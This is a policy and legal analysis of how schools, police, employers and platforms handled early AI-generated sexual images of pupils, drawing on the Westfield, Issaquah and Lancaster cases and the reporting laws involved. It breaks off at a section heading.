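# How schools, police, employers and platforms handled early AI-generated sexual images, and what that predicts for new AI harms

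## The first incidents and the rules that existed when they happened

A synthetic-image incident occurs when someone makes or shares an AI-generated or AI-altered image of a real person without that person's consent. Most people call these images deepfakes, and they are usually sexual. The sexual ones are a type of non-consensual intimate image, a term that covers any nude or sexual picture of a person, real or fake, made or shared without consent. If the person shown is under 18, the picture may also be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is sexual imagery of minors, including AI-generated imagery. US federal statutes still use the older term "child pornography".

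Victims usually report these images first to a school, a local police force, an employer or a platform. From 2017, and in US schools from 2023, staff handled these reports using laws, conduct codes and report forms that mostly did not mention AI-generated sexual images. When a complaint led nowhere, parents, reporters and legislators often blamed the lack of a specific rule. They were partly right, but how far depends on which rule is meant and on whether the person pictured was a child.

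### From face swaps to a single photograph

Sexual deepfakes date back to 2017, according to MultiState's *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes*, a December 2023 review from a firm that tracks state bills. They typically put a real person's face on someone else's body, and the main targets were celebrities and social media influencers. In Axios' *Teens exploited by fake nudes illustrate threat of unregulated AI*, Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies digital forensics, said one reason was that a deepfake used to require hundreds of thousands of images of its subject. Film actors have that many frames in public view, unlike 15-year-olds. By late 2023, Farid said, one photo was enough.

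Nudify apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, brought the problem into schools. In the policy brief *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, describes these apps as built for people with no particular skill in AI or graphics. She also notes that the apps do not consistently bar photos of minors, either in their terms of service or in practice. Some of the users are minors themselves.

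Counts from the time show the growth in deepfakes but miss almost all of the school cases. The independent researcher Genevieve Oh found more than 143,000 new deepfake videos online in 2023, more than in all earlier years combined, according to Hadero (2023), in *AI-generated nude images of teen girls spur families to push for protections*, an Associated Press report. Such research covers public websites. MultiState points out that nobody could count what people sent by text message or messaging app, and that is how pupils were sharing the pictures.

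### Westfield High School

Pfefferkorn dates the first reported US school incidents to mid-2023. The incident at Westfield High School in New Jersey drew national attention. A school spokesperson told Hadero that the events took place that summer and that the school learned of them on 20 October. Parents recalled boys acting "weird" on 16 October, which led some of the girls to ask questions, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Jersey high school ‘deepfake’ incident shows lack of legal recourse*. A lawsuit later alleged that one boy had copied photos of several girls from their social media accounts, made nudes of them with an AI app and shared the results in a Snapchat group. Singer (2024), in *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools*, reports that the principal emailed parents about a "very serious incident" and said the school believed "any created images have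 been deleted". Police, however, were investigating without access to the images, according to Ars Technica's *Teen boys use AI to make fake nudes of classmates* (2023). Four families filed police reports. One mother said administrators had told her that the accused boy was suspended for one or two days; the district, citing confidentiality, would not comment on discipline.

No local charges followed. On 24 January 2024, according to a complaint summarised in TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024), police told one girl's family that they could not use the facts the school had gathered, and that the boy and other potential witnesses had refused to talk or hand over their devices. Months earlier, the police chief and the mayor had said that courts would not admit interviews that administrators held without a parent or lawyer present. The family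 sued in federal court on 2 February, asking for $150,000 for each time the images were shared. *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation* (Moen, 2024) reports that a judge soon issued a temporary restraining order forbidding the boy to share the images or delete data from his devices. The complaint contains only allegations, but every reason it says the police gave concerned evidence rather than the lack of a crime to charge under New Jersey law.

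### An offence, a duty to report, and a school code

A category here is a named class in a law, reporting duty, conduct code or form that staff use to determine what a complaint is and what to do with it. In public debate about deepfakes, people tend to treat three kinds of category as one.

Legislators write criminal offences, which define what police and prosecutors may charge and require a high standard of proof. A duty to report requires someone to pass a suspicion on to an authority, whether or not a charge follows. The best-known example is mandated reporting, where the law requires certain people, such as teachers, to report suspected child abuse. An institution's own code or form lets a principal discipline a pupil, or a moderator remove a post, for conduct that may not be a crime.

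Because different people write these rules for different purposes, an institution can have one and lack the others. A platform that finds a fake nude of a 14-year-old has a fairly clear duty, since federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the national channel for reports of child sexual exploitation. A teacher who learns of the same picture has to look to state law. Most states require school staff to report suspected child sexual abuse, which includes using a child to produce CSAM. But a boy who runs a classmate's photo through an app has not involved her in producing anything, so the teacher may not know whether the law requires a report. Pfefferkorn traces much of the confusion among educators to this point.

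School codes also varied in whether their rules were based on harm or on tools. Almost every state requires schools to have a bullying policy, and a principal could treat fake nudes as bullying without waiting for a legislature. That would be a harm-based rule, defined by what someone does to the victim, whatever the technology. A tool-based rule is defined by the technology or the kind of file involved. Westfield's public response leaned towards tool-based rules. In a statement that Law&Crime printed, the district pointed to safeguards on "our network and school-issued devices" and promised clear guidelines for new technologies. Such safeguards have little effect on pictures that a pupil makes over the summer and shares on Snapchat. Five months after the complaint, families told Singer that the district had done little to update its policies.

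Probably very few school codes named AI-made nudes in autumn 2023, though there is no good count. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, Pfefferkorn's team interviewed 52 people, including police, platform staff and school trainers. The team concluded that even then, teachers generally lacked training for such an incident and schools tended to have no plan for one.

### What federal law already banned

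Press reports that autumn often said that no law applied. Ars Technica, following the Wall Street Journal, reported that no federal law restricted creating faked sexual images of real people. The Washington Examiner wrote that lawmakers had "yet to establish legal parameters" and relayed a policy researcher's question about whether a picture counts as child pornography if it puts an underage girl's face on an adult woman's body.

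Congress had dealt with that puzzle 27 years earlier, in 1996, when it extended the federal definition of child pornography to any image that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The wording is still in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*. A minor is identifiable if people can recognise the child as an actual person by face, likeness or some other distinguishing feature, and prosecutors do not have to prove who the child is. Lawyers call the result a morphed image. The clause is harm-based, so it applies equally to images made with scissors and glue, photo-editing software or a nudify app.

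Part of the confusion may come from a case about another clause of the 1996 act, which banned images that merely appeared to show a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck that clause down because making a picture of a child who does not exist harms no child. The Court did not rule on the morphed-image clause. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that several federal appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment does not protect morphed images, reasoning that they injure a real child's reputation, privacy and emotional health. The Eighth Circuit disagrees where nobody abused a child to make the picture, but even that court let a distribution charge stand. The paper also applies the law to the school cases, noting that teenage girls in pornographic deepfakes are identifiable minors under the morphed-image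 clause.

Prosecutors were using these laws in the same weeks that Westfield was in the news. A March 2024 FBI public notice lists two cases from November 2023. A court sentenced a child psychiatrist in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 40 years in prison for sexually exploiting a minor and for using a web-based AI application to turn pictures of real, clothed minors into CSAM. A federal jury convicted a Pittsburgh man of possessing pictures that put child actors' faces on nude bodies, a case similar to the puzzle in the Examiner.

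The federal ban did not clearly cover every fake nude. It requires "sexually explicit conduct", which for a picture showing only nudity means a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. Many nudify images would probably qualify, though a defence lawyer could contest some of them, and a fake that shows only breasts would seem to fall outside the ban. The law on possession is less clear. Pfefferkorn reads the statute as covering people who distribute morphed images, or who produce them in order to distribute them, but not people who simply possess them. The Pittsburgh jury nevertheless convicted on possession. Neither issue would have made it much harder to prosecute a boy who made explicit images of classmates and sent them to a group chat, provided the prosecutor could prove he had done so.

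### State law, and the wider gap for adults

Town police mostly bring state charges, and state law on fake images of children was patchy. Louisiana and Texas became the first states to write AI-generated content into their CSAM laws in 2023, according to MultiState's *Most States Have Enacted Sexual Deepfake Laws*. Elsewhere, coverage depended on how broadly an older statute was worded. *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for Addressing AI-Generated CSAM*, from the child-protection group CHILD USA, is the nearest thing to a full survey, but it describes the law a year later, on 31 October 2024. By then at least 39 states had statutes broad enough to potentially cover AI-made CSAM. Fifteen of them expressly banned both morphed images and realistic images of invented children, and another 14 expressly banned only morphed images. The autumn 2023 figures must have been lower, since a dozen states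 amended their CSAM laws in roughly the first half of 2024. The gaps did matter in some places, since state legislators and their aides later told Pfefferkorn's team of prosecutors who had been unable to bring charges over such images.

New Jersey's laws were probably not among the weakest. CHILD USA lists the state's statute among those that cover computer-generated images of minors. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told Hadero in December 2023 that the state's existing law on the sexual exploitation of minors might already apply to Westfield. Prosecutors in New York had fewer laws to use. In April 2023 a court there sentenced a 22-year-old man to six months in jail for posting sexual deepfakes of more than a dozen underage girls, on charges that included stalking, child endangerment and promoting a child sexual performance. Ars Technica reports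 that the district attorney, despite winning the case, complained that the state lacked adequate criminal statutes for deepfake victims, both adults and children.

For adults, the claim that there was no federal law was much closer to true. The morphed-image clause protects only minors, and so do the reporting duties of teachers and platforms. A bill from Representative Joe Morelle to make sharing deepfake pornography a federal crime had sat in Congress for months. Virginia, Hawaii and Georgia had criminalised non-consensual sexual deepfakes of adults before 2023, and Texas, Minnesota and New York did so that year. California and Illinois let victims sue but did not criminalise the conduct. Most of the remaining states had "revenge porn" statutes, written for real photographs, that did not mention fakes. Some lawyers thought those statutes were broad enough to cover them, and an attorney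 for the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey argued that existing cyber-harassment law could deal with some of the abuse. But Amanda Manyame, an adviser at the women's rights organisation Equality Now, said in The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* (2024) that US victims of deepfakes had virtually no protections.

By January 2026, 46 states had some law on sexual deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*. In autumn 2023, much still depended on whether the victim was under 18. If a New Jersey pupil made and shared explicit fakes of two classmates, one aged 17 and the other 18, he could have committed a federal crime against the younger girl, but neither Congress nor the state had yet passed a criminal law aimed at making and sharing such fakes of an adult.

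## How a complaint becomes a case

A law against fake nudes helps a victim only if her complaint reaches someone who will apply it. The complaint can stall at any of six steps. Somebody has to find out about the picture and tell an adult, and the adult has to decide what sort of problem it is. Someone then has to find proof, pass the complaint to the right office and act on it. Finally, someone has to record the incident where others can find it, or later counts will miss it.

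| Gate | Who usually decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The victim, often with friends or parents | Knowledge that the picture exists, a sense that it is a wrong, and some hope that telling an adult will help |
| Named | The first member of staff to hear the complaint, such as a teacher, desk officer, manager or moderator | A category that seems to fit |
| Evidenced | A principal, detective or platform investigator | The picture, the account or device it came from, and witnesses who will talk |
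| Routed | The same member of staff, or a supervisor | Somewhere to send the complaint, and a duty or at least permission to send it |
| Acted on | A principal, prosecutor, employer or moderator | Authority, time and willingness |
| Recorded | Whoever fills in the form or closes the file | A code or field that someone else could search for later |

These steps don't always happen in the same order. A teacher required to report suspected abuse must do so without waiting for proof, and a CyberTipline report creates a record before anyone acts on it. A principal can suspend a pupil and write down almost nothing.

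### Finding out and telling someone

The standard account of what happens before anyone complains, from the sociology of law, is *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981). It divides the process into "naming", when people recognise that an experience has injured them; "blaming", when they hold somebody responsible; and "claiming", when they ask that person or organisation for a remedy. In one of its examples, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Their condition, asbestosis, became grounds for compensation only when they began to see it as a problem.

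All of this belongs to the noticed gate. Despite the similar terms, "naming" in this theory happens in the victim's own mind, while the named gate concerns what a member of staff calls her complaint.

The victim of a fake nude may not know the picture exists. At Westfield, months passed before girls began asking questions, and a new law would not have helped them find out sooner. Once a girl finds out, she hardly needs a legal term to know that someone has wronged her. Telling an adult is harder, because a parent, a principal and a police officer may all ask to see the picture.

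According to Felstiner and colleagues, most potential disputes end at these early steps, often because people complain to those close to them and never to whoever is responsible. They were therefore wary of reforms such as legal aid and small claims courts, which they suspected would mainly help people already in a dispute. The same objection applies to a new deepfake offence, which lets prosecutors bring charges but does not help a girl who tells only her best friend.

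The objection is weaker if people consider what will happen next when they decide whether to complain. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that they do, and that needs become visible when an institution signals that it is ready to help. In one survey, just over 1 per cent of Detroit residents said they needed a lawyer for a domestic matter, yet about 40 per cent of clients at legal aid and neighbourhood law offices had originally come about domestic problems. The comparison is weak evidence, because the first figure is a share of residents and the second is a share of people who had already gone to a law office, but the general point is plausible. A line about fake nudes in a pupil handbook might persuade some girls that the school would take them seriously. If so, a school that has no category for fake nudes will receive fewer complaints about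 them.

### No box on the form

Someone who does speak up may find that the listener has no word for the problem. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, contrasts two people in this position. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after persistent sexual advances from her boss, before the term "sexual harassment" existed. When she applied for unemployment insurance and had to explain why she had quit, she cited "personal reasons" and her claim failed, as Falbo recounts in *Hermeneutical Injustice* (2022). Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, understands that a religious fanatic is stalking him and could explain it to almost anyone, but the police have no box on their form for it.

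Fricker treats both as cases of hermeneutical injustice. In such cases, people cannot make an important experience understood because shared concepts do not cover it, and they or their group had less than a fair say in forming those concepts. Wood could not fully explain the experience even to herself. The girls at Westfield were closer to Joe, since they could say what the boys had done and newspapers were already using the word "deepfake" widely. The theory therefore explains more about the named gate than about the noticed gate. Fricker also considers a listener who fails to understand normally blameless, unless the listener resists a new idea out of self-interest.

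At this gate, staff who have no suitable category for a complaint are more likely to give it the wrong name than no name at all. Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face, have wide discretion and never have enough time. They cannot treat every person individually, so they sort people into types, and their routines in effect become public policy. When the official categories do not work, they make up their own. A principal with no rule on synthetic images will probably call the incident bullying, misuse of a phone, a prank or "drama". That choice decides much of what follows, because a school handles a prank with a talking-to but reports suspected child sexual abuse to the authorities.

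Routines can also give staff what Lipsky calls "a legitimate excuse for not dealing flexibly", since fairness seems to require treating everyone alike. If a principal tells a mother that the school has no policy on AI images, the mother would have trouble telling whether the principal really doesn't know what to do or just wants to end the conversation.

### Proof, referral and action

Detectives use the category of offence to decide whether to investigate and what to look for. A missing category matters less directly once an investigation starts, because a detective needs the picture and the device whatever the offence. But an officer who believes no crime has taken place has no basis for seeking a search warrant, so a gap in the law, or a mistaken belief in one, can later look like a lack of evidence. Westfield does not fit that pattern very well, because the obstacles in the family's complaint,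 such as witnesses who would not hand over their devices, could have arisen with real photographs too.

Where a complaint goes depends much more on how it is categorized. Lipsky describes how receptionists and clerks screen people before they reach anyone with authority, and how staff save effort by referring cases elsewhere or adopting a colleague's judgement. A teacher can tell the principal about a fake nude, and the principal can ask the district's lawyer, without any of them deciding whether to call the police. A clear duty to report makes it harder to pass that decision along. The later disputes at schools in Issaquah, Washington, and Lancaster, Pennsylvania, were largely about whether such a duty existed.

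Even a clear rule does not guarantee action. Boston once had a category for bad housing, a complaint procedure and inspectors whose job was to follow it. Inspectors had to make more than one attempt to contact a tenant who had complained, but some learned to telephone when the tenant was unlikely to be in, and after three visits to an empty home they could drop the case. Lipsky attributes such behaviour mostly to the pressure of work, which also leads staff to define their jobs more narrowly. A police officer who sees the job as keeping the peace may see an unlawful act, make no arrest and feel that the job is done. Similarly, a school principal might separate two pupils, calm both sets of parents and consider the matter closed.

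### What goes in the file

Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) examines classification systems, from medical diagnoses to race under apartheid. People seldom notice such systems until they break down or somebody contests them. Bowker and Star write that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable but still an ethical choice. If a school files a fake nude of a girl under "misuse of technology" instead of "sexual harassment", the entry reflects the concerns of whoever runs the network rather than hers. Either label would be true, but a researcher looking for harm to pupils would probably find the case only if it was filed as sexual harassment.

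Entries also do not always show what staff thought had happened. Bowker and Star mention research on psychiatrists who use official diagnostic labels to communicate with each other and with their accounting departments, often without believing in the categories. Changing an official list is also slow and can be contentious. Before the US government decided in 1997 to let people choose more than one race in its statistics, supporters marched on Washington and several civil rights groups objected. The change was going to cost at least several million dollars.

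Cases that fit no existing category usually end up under "other". Star's *Residual Categories* (2010) uses the early years of AIDS to show what this can hide. Doctors first associated the disease with gay men, and for several years patients such as blood transfusion recipients remained puzzling cases that fit no category. The rules for adding a category can make this worse. The official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups, for jobs that too few people held to justify a separate entry. Star points out that such a rule would make "prime minister" a leftover, and that a similar rule for diseases would lose rare cases of bubonic plague. For a new kind of harm, the problem is circular, because officials wait for large numbers before they add a code, and they cannot get those numbers without one.

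A low count is therefore hard to interpret. Felstiner and colleagues warn that litigation rates, like crime rates, can be "produced" and manipulated. Better forms would solve only part of the problem, since many injuries that people never perceive "have no hope of being recorded", according to *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*. When a school district reports no synthetic-image incidents, it may have had none, its pupils may have told nobody, or the clerk may have recorded every incident as bullying.

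### Multiplying the gates

A simple model shows how losses at several gates add up:

recorded cases = incidents × the pass rate at each gate

The following example uses invented figures. It starts with 100 incidents that victims have already discovered and treats routing and action as a single step.

| Step | Pass rate | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| The victim finds out | – | 100 |
| She tells an adult | 0.5 | 50 |
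| Staff name the incident correctly | 0.4 | 20 |
| Someone secures evidence | 0.5 | 10 |
| Staff route the complaint and someone acts | 0.5 | 5 |
| Someone records it so that others can find it | 0.3 | 1.5 |

No single rate looks disastrous, but together they leave only 1.5 per cent of incidents on record. If a new law or policy doubled the naming rate to 0.8, that share would rise to 3 per cent. If staff named every incident correctly, it would rise to 3.75 per cent, and raising all five rates by a fifth would achieve almost exactly the same. Perfect record-keeping alone would raise it to 5 per cent but would not help any additional victims, because the victims in those cases had already got a response.

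Real gates affect one another, so an estimate that treats them as independent can be too low or too high. A clear category might encourage more girls to come forward and prompt staff to save evidence sooner. If the naming rate doubled and the rates for telling and for evidence both rose to 0.7, there would be about 5.9 recorded cases, nearly four times the original 1.5. But staff may have time to act on only five complaints. Doubling the naming rate would then send them 20 complaints with evidence instead of 10, they would act on a quarter instead of half, and the number of recorded cases would stay at 1.5. This is consistent with Lipsky's argument that agencies respond to extra demand by rationing in some other way unless they get more resources.

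Averages also hide differences between victims. Felstiner and colleagues thought that social position affects every step of a dispute. If half of all victims pass each of two gates 90 per cent of the time and the other half pass each only 10 per cent of the time, the average rate at each gate is 50 per cent. The simple model therefore predicts that 25 victims in 100 will pass both gates, but 41 will, and about 40 of them come from the more fortunate half. The model helps show why one reform may change little, but it cannot forecast the effect of a particular law.

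### Sexual harassment and "revenge porn"

There is good evidence from before AI that naming a harm can matter. In 1975 Carmita Wood turned to a group of women at Cornell that included Lin Farley, who was teaching a course on women and work. They needed a name for the subject of a public meeting they were planning, and settled on "sexual harassment". According to Fricker, the women then demanded that the term enter the wider vocabulary. A name also helps victims find each other. Star makes a similar point about illness, contrasting a lone teenager with an AIDS-related cancer in 1979 with people who know that millions share their condition and can form a movement.

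Federal law had prohibited sex discrimination in employment since 1964, but in *Barnes v. Train* (1974) a judge dismissed the complaint of a woman who said she had lost her job for refusing her supervisor's advances. The judge reasoned that the supervisor had punished her for refusing an affair, not for being a woman. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1977. Two years later the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon set out the full argument that sexual harassment is sex discrimination. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), more than a decade after Wood's group chose the name, the Supreme Court accepted that sexual harassment can be sex discrimination. Congress did not have to pass a new ban on harassment at work because the 1964 law was already broad enough, as the 1996 clause on morphed images was at the time of Westfield.

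The name "revenge porn" was less successful, because many people who share someone's private sexual images without consent do it for money, for attention or to amuse their friends, rather than for revenge. The law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks argued in 2014 that states should make such sharing a crime, and most states soon did. But some legislatures required prosecutors to prove an intent to harass or harm the victim, and most had real photographs in mind. A boy who shared a fake nude to amuse his friends could therefore fall outside such a law on both counts, even though his victim suffered much the same harm as the people it was meant to protect.

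### Other reasons a complaint might stall

If the main problem is that existing rules have no category for AI-made sexual images, the same staff should handle real and fake images differently. A school that promptly reports a leaked photograph of a pupil would hesitate over an AI-made one, and staff would ask lawyers or the police how to classify it. That hesitation should fade once a rule names such images. Several other explanations are at least as plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

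If a school wants to protect its reputation, it would probably be as slow to report real photographs as AI-generated ones, and slowest when a report would bring in the police or the press. It might discipline the boy quickly and privately while telling parents very little. Staff would delay reporting even when they knew they had a clear duty to do it, which confusion about categories cannot explain. Falbo describes a related idea from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, "willful hermeneutical ignorance", in which people in dominant positions refuse to use concepts that others have already worked out. A telling sign of this would be a principal who keeps calling the pictures a prank after parents have explained what they are and shown the principal the law.

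Staff may also disbelieve girls and women, or believe them but play down what happened. Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where a listener's prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility. Falbo argues that having familiar words for an offence does not prevent this. After a court convicted the Stanford swimmer Brock Turner of sexually assaulting Chanel Miller, some of his supporters still would not call it assault, and the judge sentenced him to six months in jail. Falbo argues that people saw Turner as a "golden boy" and could not reconcile that image with their idea of a rapist. Miller's complaint had by then got through the police and a trial, so the case is better evidence of how people judge an offender than of why complaints disappear early on. In another of Falbo's examples, a 16-year-old charged with rape had reportedly sent his friends a video with a message that used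 the word "rape". The judge refused to let prosecutors try him as an adult, citing his good family and college prospects.

If disbelief is the main cause, outcomes should depend on who complains and who is accused, even when the pictures and the rules are the same. Boys who report fake nudes of themselves might get a quicker response than girls do, and star athletes accused of making such images might be treated more leniently. A girl who reports a fake may also have to convince adults who suspect the picture is real.

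If deepfake complaints stall because offices lack staff or skill, other complaints that take a lot of work, such as online stalking or threats from anonymous accounts, should stall there too. A police department with a digital forensics unit should do better than a neighbouring department without one under the same state law, and creating a new offence without adding money or training should make little difference.

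Finally, evidence may disappear. Snapchat, for example, deletes messages by default. If this stops most cases, success should depend on how soon someone complained and whether anyone had saved a copy. Good screenshots would determine whether a case went forward, under old laws as well as new ones. Threats and real nudes sent through the same apps should be about as hard to prosecute as AI-generated images.

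Researchers could separate these explanations much better by comparing how offices handle complaints about real and fake images, and how the same offices handle complaints before and after a new rule. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Individual cases can still help, particularly those where staff had a clear category for the complaint and did nothing, or had no category and acted anyway.

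## Whether schools had to report

Two incidents from autumn 2023 left unusually full records of why school staff did not immediately notify the authorities. In Issaquah, Washington, police wrote down what administrators told them, almost day by day. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the district attorney investigated whether school officials had broken the state's reporting law and published the reasons for clearing them. Neither state's reporting law mentioned fake images, which partly explains both delays, though in different ways.

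### Six days in Issaquah

Police recorded that a 14-year-old boy at Issaquah High School, in the Seattle suburbs, had made fake nudes of at least six girls aged 14 and 15, and allegedly of a school official. Students saw the pictures on Snapchat and at school. The Bellevue Reporter's *Schools navigate the new world of explicit AI-generated images* (2024) uses the police report to describe the next few days.

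Staff first heard a rumour of the images on Wednesday 18 October 2023. They began contacting parents whose daughters might be affected and kept the inquiry inside the school. On Thursday afternoon an assistant principal interviewed the boy. On Friday a parent who had learned little from the school filed a "sex offense report" with the police, and two more parents later did the same. When police called the school, the assistant principal said the boy had admitted making some of the images, she had found none on his phone, and the school was "still looking into the situation".

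A detective called again on Monday. The assistant principal said the police would need a search warrant to see the school's documents. When the detective asked why she had not reported the incident, she asked what she was supposed to report. The detective told her that she was a mandated reporter and had to report sexual abuse to law enforcement. According to the detective's notes, the assistant principal also said that she needed to get a couple more things done before reporting the crime, and that everything had happened on Friday, which left no time. When asked, she said she had interviewed the boy on Thursday afternoon.

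On Tuesday, detectives interviewed pupils after friction with the principal and assistant principal over how to conduct the interviews. The detectives again told the administrators that they had a duty to report. That afternoon, six days after staff first heard of the images, the assistant principal filed a report with Child Protective Services, the state's child-welfare agency.

Her question to the detective was ambiguous. She may have thought that nobody had to report a fake picture, or she may have meant that she had no picture, since she had found nothing on the phone. The district later took the first position. In an email to the Issaquah Reporter, which the Bellevue Reporter quoted, a spokesperson said the district's lawyers believed it was "not required to report fake images to the police". This reading makes the duty to report depend on the tool used to make the image. The statement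 also covers only reports to the police and leaves open whether staff should have told child-welfare officials.

The district's own written procedure covered administrators who were unsure whether a fake nude counted as abuse, or who had not seen one. Staff "need not verify that a child has in fact been abused", and they should report any information that might reasonably relate to abuse or neglect. The procedure also encouraged them to call Child Protective Services to discuss the circumstances and decide whether a report was needed. By the time police first called, the administrator also had the boy's admission.

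### How real the legal doubt was

The district's lawyers had reason to say the law was unclear. Washington's reporting law covered sexual exploitation but did not mention fabricated images, and legislators did not change the reporting duty when they extended the state's child pornography offences to such images in March 2024.

Wei, Yeung and colleagues, a research team in Seattle, faced the same question with no school's reputation to protect. They were studying teachers' views on fake nudes for *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this* (2025), and their jobs at a public university made them mandated reporters. They consulted specialists in child abuse before they began and still treated the status of such images as "an evolving legal area". They warned every teacher in advance about what the researchers might have to report, and obtained a federal certificate that protects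 participants' privacy even against legal demands. An assistant principal probably could not have settled in an afternoon a question that experts had left open after months of preparation.

But real doubt about the law does not explain everything she told the detective. She said that she would report the crime after finishing a few other things, and that she had lacked time. People who believe they have no duty to report don't usually give those reasons. The notes are a police officer's summary of a tense call, and she may have been giving any answer she thought would be accepted. Still, two of the three reasons the detective recorded concern the school's wish to finish its own inquiry first.

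Other details also suggest that administrators were treating the images as a disciplinary matter. 404 Media's *What Was She Supposed to Report?*, also based on the police report, says police were frustrated that administrators had tried to handle the incident internally. The school had also put a staff member who was a victim of one of the fakes in charge of its inquiry, which administrators would presumably not have done if they thought they had evidence of a crime. The district seems to have kept treating the images as a disciplinary matter. Asked months later whether it would revise its policies, a spokesman pointed to the student handbook and said that the district did not accept bullying, harassment or mistreatment. The parents and the police had called the conduct a sex offence from the first day they dealt with it.

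The demand for a warrant is weaker evidence of a cover-up than it seems. Pfefferkorn notes that student privacy laws restrict what schools can disclose, so a cautious administrator might have asked for a warrant whatever the files contained.

Schools in other states went to the police, although their reporting rules seem to have been no clearer than Issaquah's. In February 2024 administrators at Beverly Vista Middle School in California learned that five boys had made fakes of 16 girls. They told police and parents, even though lawyers were still unsure whether the pictures met the state's definition of pornography. In New Jersey, Westfield's spokesperson said the school had promptly notified the police. Issaquah therefore did not have to wait, although the missing category made waiting easier.

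On balance, the category explains the district's legal position well but only partly explains how its staff acted that week. The delay was modest, at six days including a weekend. It is harder to say whether the school would have reported at all if the detectives had not insisted.

### The tip at Lancaster Country Day

The delay at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, lasted more than six months. Two 14-year-old boys used a private chat on Discord, a messaging platform, to exchange fake nudes of girls they knew. In November 2023, according to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, one of them sent a picture to a different group chat of schoolmates, apparently by mistake. A pupil in that group deleted the picture and removed the boy from the chat.

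The same month, someone sent an anonymous tip to Safe2Say Something, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's tip line for threats to school safety. The tipster named a pupil, said he was rumoured to have AI-altered nudes of other students, and said he had sent them through Discord or another texting app. The tip was probably more complete than most first reports of a new kind of harm. Nobody at the school needed a new concept to understand it, because it identified the suspect, the technology and the likely place to look.

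The school received the tip but told neither the local police nor ChildLine, the state's hotline for suspected child abuse. Families who are now suing allege that the school did little more than interview the boy, who denied the accusation. They say staff did not interview other pupils, examine any devices or tell the parents of girls who might be in the pictures, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). The school says that it did investigate and that it reported its findings to the Attorney General in December 2023.

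In May 2024 the school received more information about the same allegations. One mother told The Inquirer, in *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse*, that she had picked up her daughter from school and found her crying about "naked pictures of me at school". The mother told the principal that she would call the police if the school would not. According to the families' complaint, a parent made the first police report on 29 May. The school filed a ChildLine report on 4 June but still did not contact the police itself.

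Detectives first identified 22 victims, then 46 by November 2024, according to GovTech, and 60 by that December. All were female, 48 were pupils at the school and all but one were under 18. Discord's records contained 347 images and videos. The boys had taken their source pictures in 2023 and 2024, and the families allege that the two kept making fakes until at least May 2024. It is unclear how many of the 347 were made after the tip, but an earlier police inquiry might have prevented any that were.

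Most of the older pupils walked out of class on 8 November 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The head of school and the board president resigned that month, a day after parents filed the first lawsuit.

### The district attorney's reasoning

In December 2024 District Attorney Heather Adams announced charges against the two boys and, in the same statement, explained why the school's staff would not face charges. The two decisions applied different laws to the same pictures.

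Prosecutors charged each boy with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, 59 of possessing child pornography and 59 of disseminating photographs, along with conspiracy and several obscenity offences. All of these were already crimes in Pennsylvania. Legislators had just amended two criminal statutes to cover AI-generated sexual images of minors expressly, but the amendments did not take effect until 20 December, after prosecutors had announced the charges. Prosecutors evidently thought they could act without the new law, and Adams's office had already brought charges in at least one earlier case involving AI-made pornography of underage victims.

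Adams accepted that the school's officials were mandated reporters. But mandated reporters must report "child abuse" as the state's Child Protective Services law defines it, and that definition excludes harm that one child does to another, except for a list of offences that staff must report even when the offender is a child. Adams found that none of the charges was on that list. School officials therefore had no duty to call ChildLine in November 2023, so nobody could have committed the crime of failing to report.

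Prosecutors charged two boys with 59 counts each of an offence called sexual abuse of children, but the same office concluded that their conduct was not child abuse under the reporting law. Each conclusion may be right under its own statute. The reporting law's exemption presumably exists to keep playground fights off a hotline intended mainly for abuse by adults, but the list of exceptions to it does not include these crimes.

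The reasoning also has little to do with AI. If the boys had been sharing real nude photographs of their classmates, the exemption for harm between children would still have applied, and the same offences would have been missing from the list. Adams's argument in Lancaster depended on the offender's age, whereas the Issaquah district's lawyers distinguished real images from fake ones, as one would expect if the novelty of the technology were the obstacle.

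Adams nevertheless described the problem as one of AI and urged legislators to add "AI child pornography" to the reporting law. Wording that narrow could require staff to report a boy who shares a fake nude of a classmate but not one who shares a real nude. Pfefferkorn recommends that states cover both. Pennsylvania passed deepfake laws in 2024 and 2025, but Public Source found that state law still did not address mandated reporters.

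Disputes about the duty to report also arise in cases without AI. The same prosecutors reviewed whether employees had failed to report hazing on a football team in one other school district and alleged indecent exposure on a lacrosse team in another. They charged a former teacher and three students in the hazing case and found no wilful violation of the reporting law in the lacrosse case, according to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office's *Former teacher, three students charged in Manheim Central football team hazing* (2026).

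### Why nobody called the police

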